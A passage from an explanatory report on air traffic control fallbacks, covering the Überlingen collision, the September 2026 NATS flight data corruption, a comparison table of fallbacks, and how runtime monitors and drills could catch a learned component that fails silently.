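One controller was working alone while his colleague rested. The ground-based conflict alert was out of service for maintenance, according to Flight International's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. By the time the controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend, he could no longer ensure the required separation.

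The last safeguard was TCAS, the collision avoidance equipment on both aircraft. It alerted the Boeing's crew to nearby traffic 50 seconds before the collision and, 14 seconds later, instructed them to descend, which they did. It instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb, but they kept following the controller's instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew told Zurich air traffic control that they were descending 13 seconds before the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

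TCAS was independent of the ground equipment and, judging by the sequence of events, gave instructions that would have moved the aircraft apart. It failed as a fallback because one crew received conflicting instructions from the controller and TCAS. The BFU found that the international and national rules on TCAS, and the manufacturer's and operators' procedures, were incomplete and partly contradictory. It recommended that controllers automatically receive the instructions TCAS gives to pilots.

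The other safeguards may also have been missing for a common reason, since light traffic makes night a natural time for both maintenance and rest. The BFU found that the Swiss air navigation company had tolerated single-controller working on quiet nights for years. As a hypothetical example, the conflict alert might be out of service for 40 hours a year, and the second controller might rest for four hours every night. If maintenance fell at random times, the two gaps would overlap for less than seven hours a year. If technicians always did it during the rest period, they would overlap for all 40. A manager who assessed each gap separately could miss how much they overlap.

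Flight International reports that the job had needed at least two people to be safe and that the company later assigned three. A provider with a learned conflict detector could be tempted to assign fewer controllers, even though the second controller may be the only person free to notice when the detector is wrong.

### Corrupted flight data in September 2026

In the fifth case, the failed system kept running. On 8 September 2026, NATS's central flight data system was processing a manual request for an aircraft identification code when a more urgent message interrupted it. A software defect kept the request from restarting correctly, which corrupted some later updates to flight data. The sequence took about a millisecond, according to Gulf News' *A millisecond software glitch led to more than 2,000 cancelled UK flights*.

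According to Eastern Eye's *How did a software glitch lasting milliseconds ground thousands of flights?*, the corruption began at around 10:00, but NATS took about two and a half hours to recognise the scale of the problem. At 12:45 NATS stopped all departures from British airports. The flight data system's link to the London control centre also dropped, as it was designed to after a serious processing error. Infosecurity Magazine's *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m*, which summarises a study by the Cyber Monitoring Centre, puts the loss of the link at 13:32. If that is right, the automatic protection acted about three and a half hours after the first corrupted data and 47 minutes after staff began to stop traffic.

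It is uncertain whether NATS declared a major incident before or after losing the link. The magazine reports that it did so afterwards, but NATS (2026) says its chief executive told government officials at 13:25 that a major incident was under way. NATS's account is preliminary, and the CAA is conducting an independent review. The CAA plans to publish initial findings by the end of January 2027, according to CAPA's *UK NATS publishes report on Prestwick centre technical issue in Sep-2026*.

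Controllers still had radar and could talk to pilots. They used a fallback procedure they had practised and coordinated aircraft handovers to neighbouring centres by hand. This took more work, so NATS reduced the traffic in each sector. Arrivals soon exceeded departures and airports ran short of space, so some aircraft already in the air had to divert. NATS handled 6,094 flights that day instead of the roughly 8,000 it had forecast.

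Engineers restored the system within three and a half hours, but the restrictions lasted about six hours, and airlines needed more than two days to clear the backlog of passengers. The Cyber Monitoring Centre put the cost to the British economy at about £33 million, almost all of it borne by airlines and other organisations. A provider that weighs the cost of a better backup only against its own losses will therefore probably spend too little on it.

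NATS said this failure was unrelated to the one in 2023. According to the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Aviation, Department for Transport* (2026), NATS and the other organisations involved had completed 32 of the 2023 panel's 34 recommendations or adopted them in their operations by March 2026. Those changes could not remove an unknown defect in an old system. The CAA panel had noted that the old system's replacement, first planned for the 2000s, was now due in 2030, by which time the staff who understood the old system would have retired.

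### How the fallbacks compare

The table describes the main fallback in each of the larger cases. "Announced" means that a clear signal told people to switch to it.

| Case | Fallback | Independent | Announced | Practised | Large enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen, 2002 | Collision avoidance on board | Yes | Yes, in the cockpit | Under contradictory rules | Probably, if both crews had obeyed |
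| UK flight plans, 2023 | Second computer | No, same software | Yes | Automatic | No, it failed at once |
| UK flight plans, 2023 | Manual entry | Yes | Yes | For small corrections | No, under 10 per cent of the normal rate |
| UK radar, 2025 | Backup radar system | Enough to survive the fault | Yes | Not reported | Yes, with less traffic during the switch |
| UK flight data, September 2026 | Manual coordination | Largely | Late | Yes | Only with less traffic |
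| Philadelphia, September 2026 | Second communications line | Separate cable | Yes, but the line was already cut | Automatic | No, it was unavailable |

In the British outages, controllers kept their radios and had radar data from the main system or a backup. This was enough to keep aircraft apart only if there were fewer of them, so controllers reduced traffic, and the failures caused delays and cancellations instead of collisions. The Überlingen collision, the only case with deaths, happened on a quiet night, when cutting traffic would have helped little. The controller needed a second person or a working alert to notice the two aircraft in time.

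The Philadelphia outage was worse than the British ones because it took away the radar and radio that controllers need for manual control. A provider can plan for the loss of a machine-learning tool by assuming that controllers will take over using radar and radio, but it then has to check that these cannot fail at the same time as the tool.

Practice helped most when staff had prepared for a failure as large as the one they faced. The British staff who entered flight plans by hand knew their terminals, but they had learned to correct occasional errors, not to take over the computer's work. Dispatchers could be similarly unprepared if they practised correcting single recommendations from a learned rescheduling tool but never had to plan the response to a whole disruption without it. Practice could not help the Cambrian signallers, because their display was out of date.

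### When a component fails without stopping

The flight-planning program of 2023 stopped within seconds and raised an alarm, which alerted engineers that they needed to start the fallback. A learned component given the same plan would probably have returned a plausible but wrong route, with no alarm to warn controllers against using it, unless its developers had added a check.

The closest parallel from a conventional system is the corrupted flight data of September 2026. London Area Control handles about 6,500 flights on a typical September day, or about 680 in two and a half hours if traffic is spread evenly over 24 hours. Only some of the flights that morning had corrupted data. But if a learned conflict detector went wrong for two and a half hours without anyone noticing, controllers could rely on it for hundreds of flights before the fallback began.

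A second copy of the detector would not help. Unlike the 2023 backup, which failed visibly, it would give the same wrong answer as the first, and the agreement might make controllers more confident in the error.

A runtime monitor can provide the missing alarm, but its designers also have to choose how much it switches off. If it withdrew the learned component everywhere after one strange input, a single flight could again disrupt a whole country. It could instead reject the output for that flight, refer the case to a person and count the rejections. Suppose it normally rejected 1 flight plan in 1,000. At 800 plans an hour, staff would receive about one every 75 minutes, well within the 60 an hour they could process by hand in 2023. If the rejections were independent, six or more in an hour would occur by chance only about once in seven months, so that many would be a good reason to stop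 using the component altogether.

Counting rejections would answer part of NATS's argument for stopping, since the count indicates whether one plan or many are affected. But the count does not include wrong outputs that the monitor accepts. The provider depends on someone noticing those, and drills that begin with an alarm do not train people to notice them. A better exercise would feed false but plausible predictions into a simulator without warning, then measure how long controllers took to stop relying on them and how many aircraft they had handled by then.
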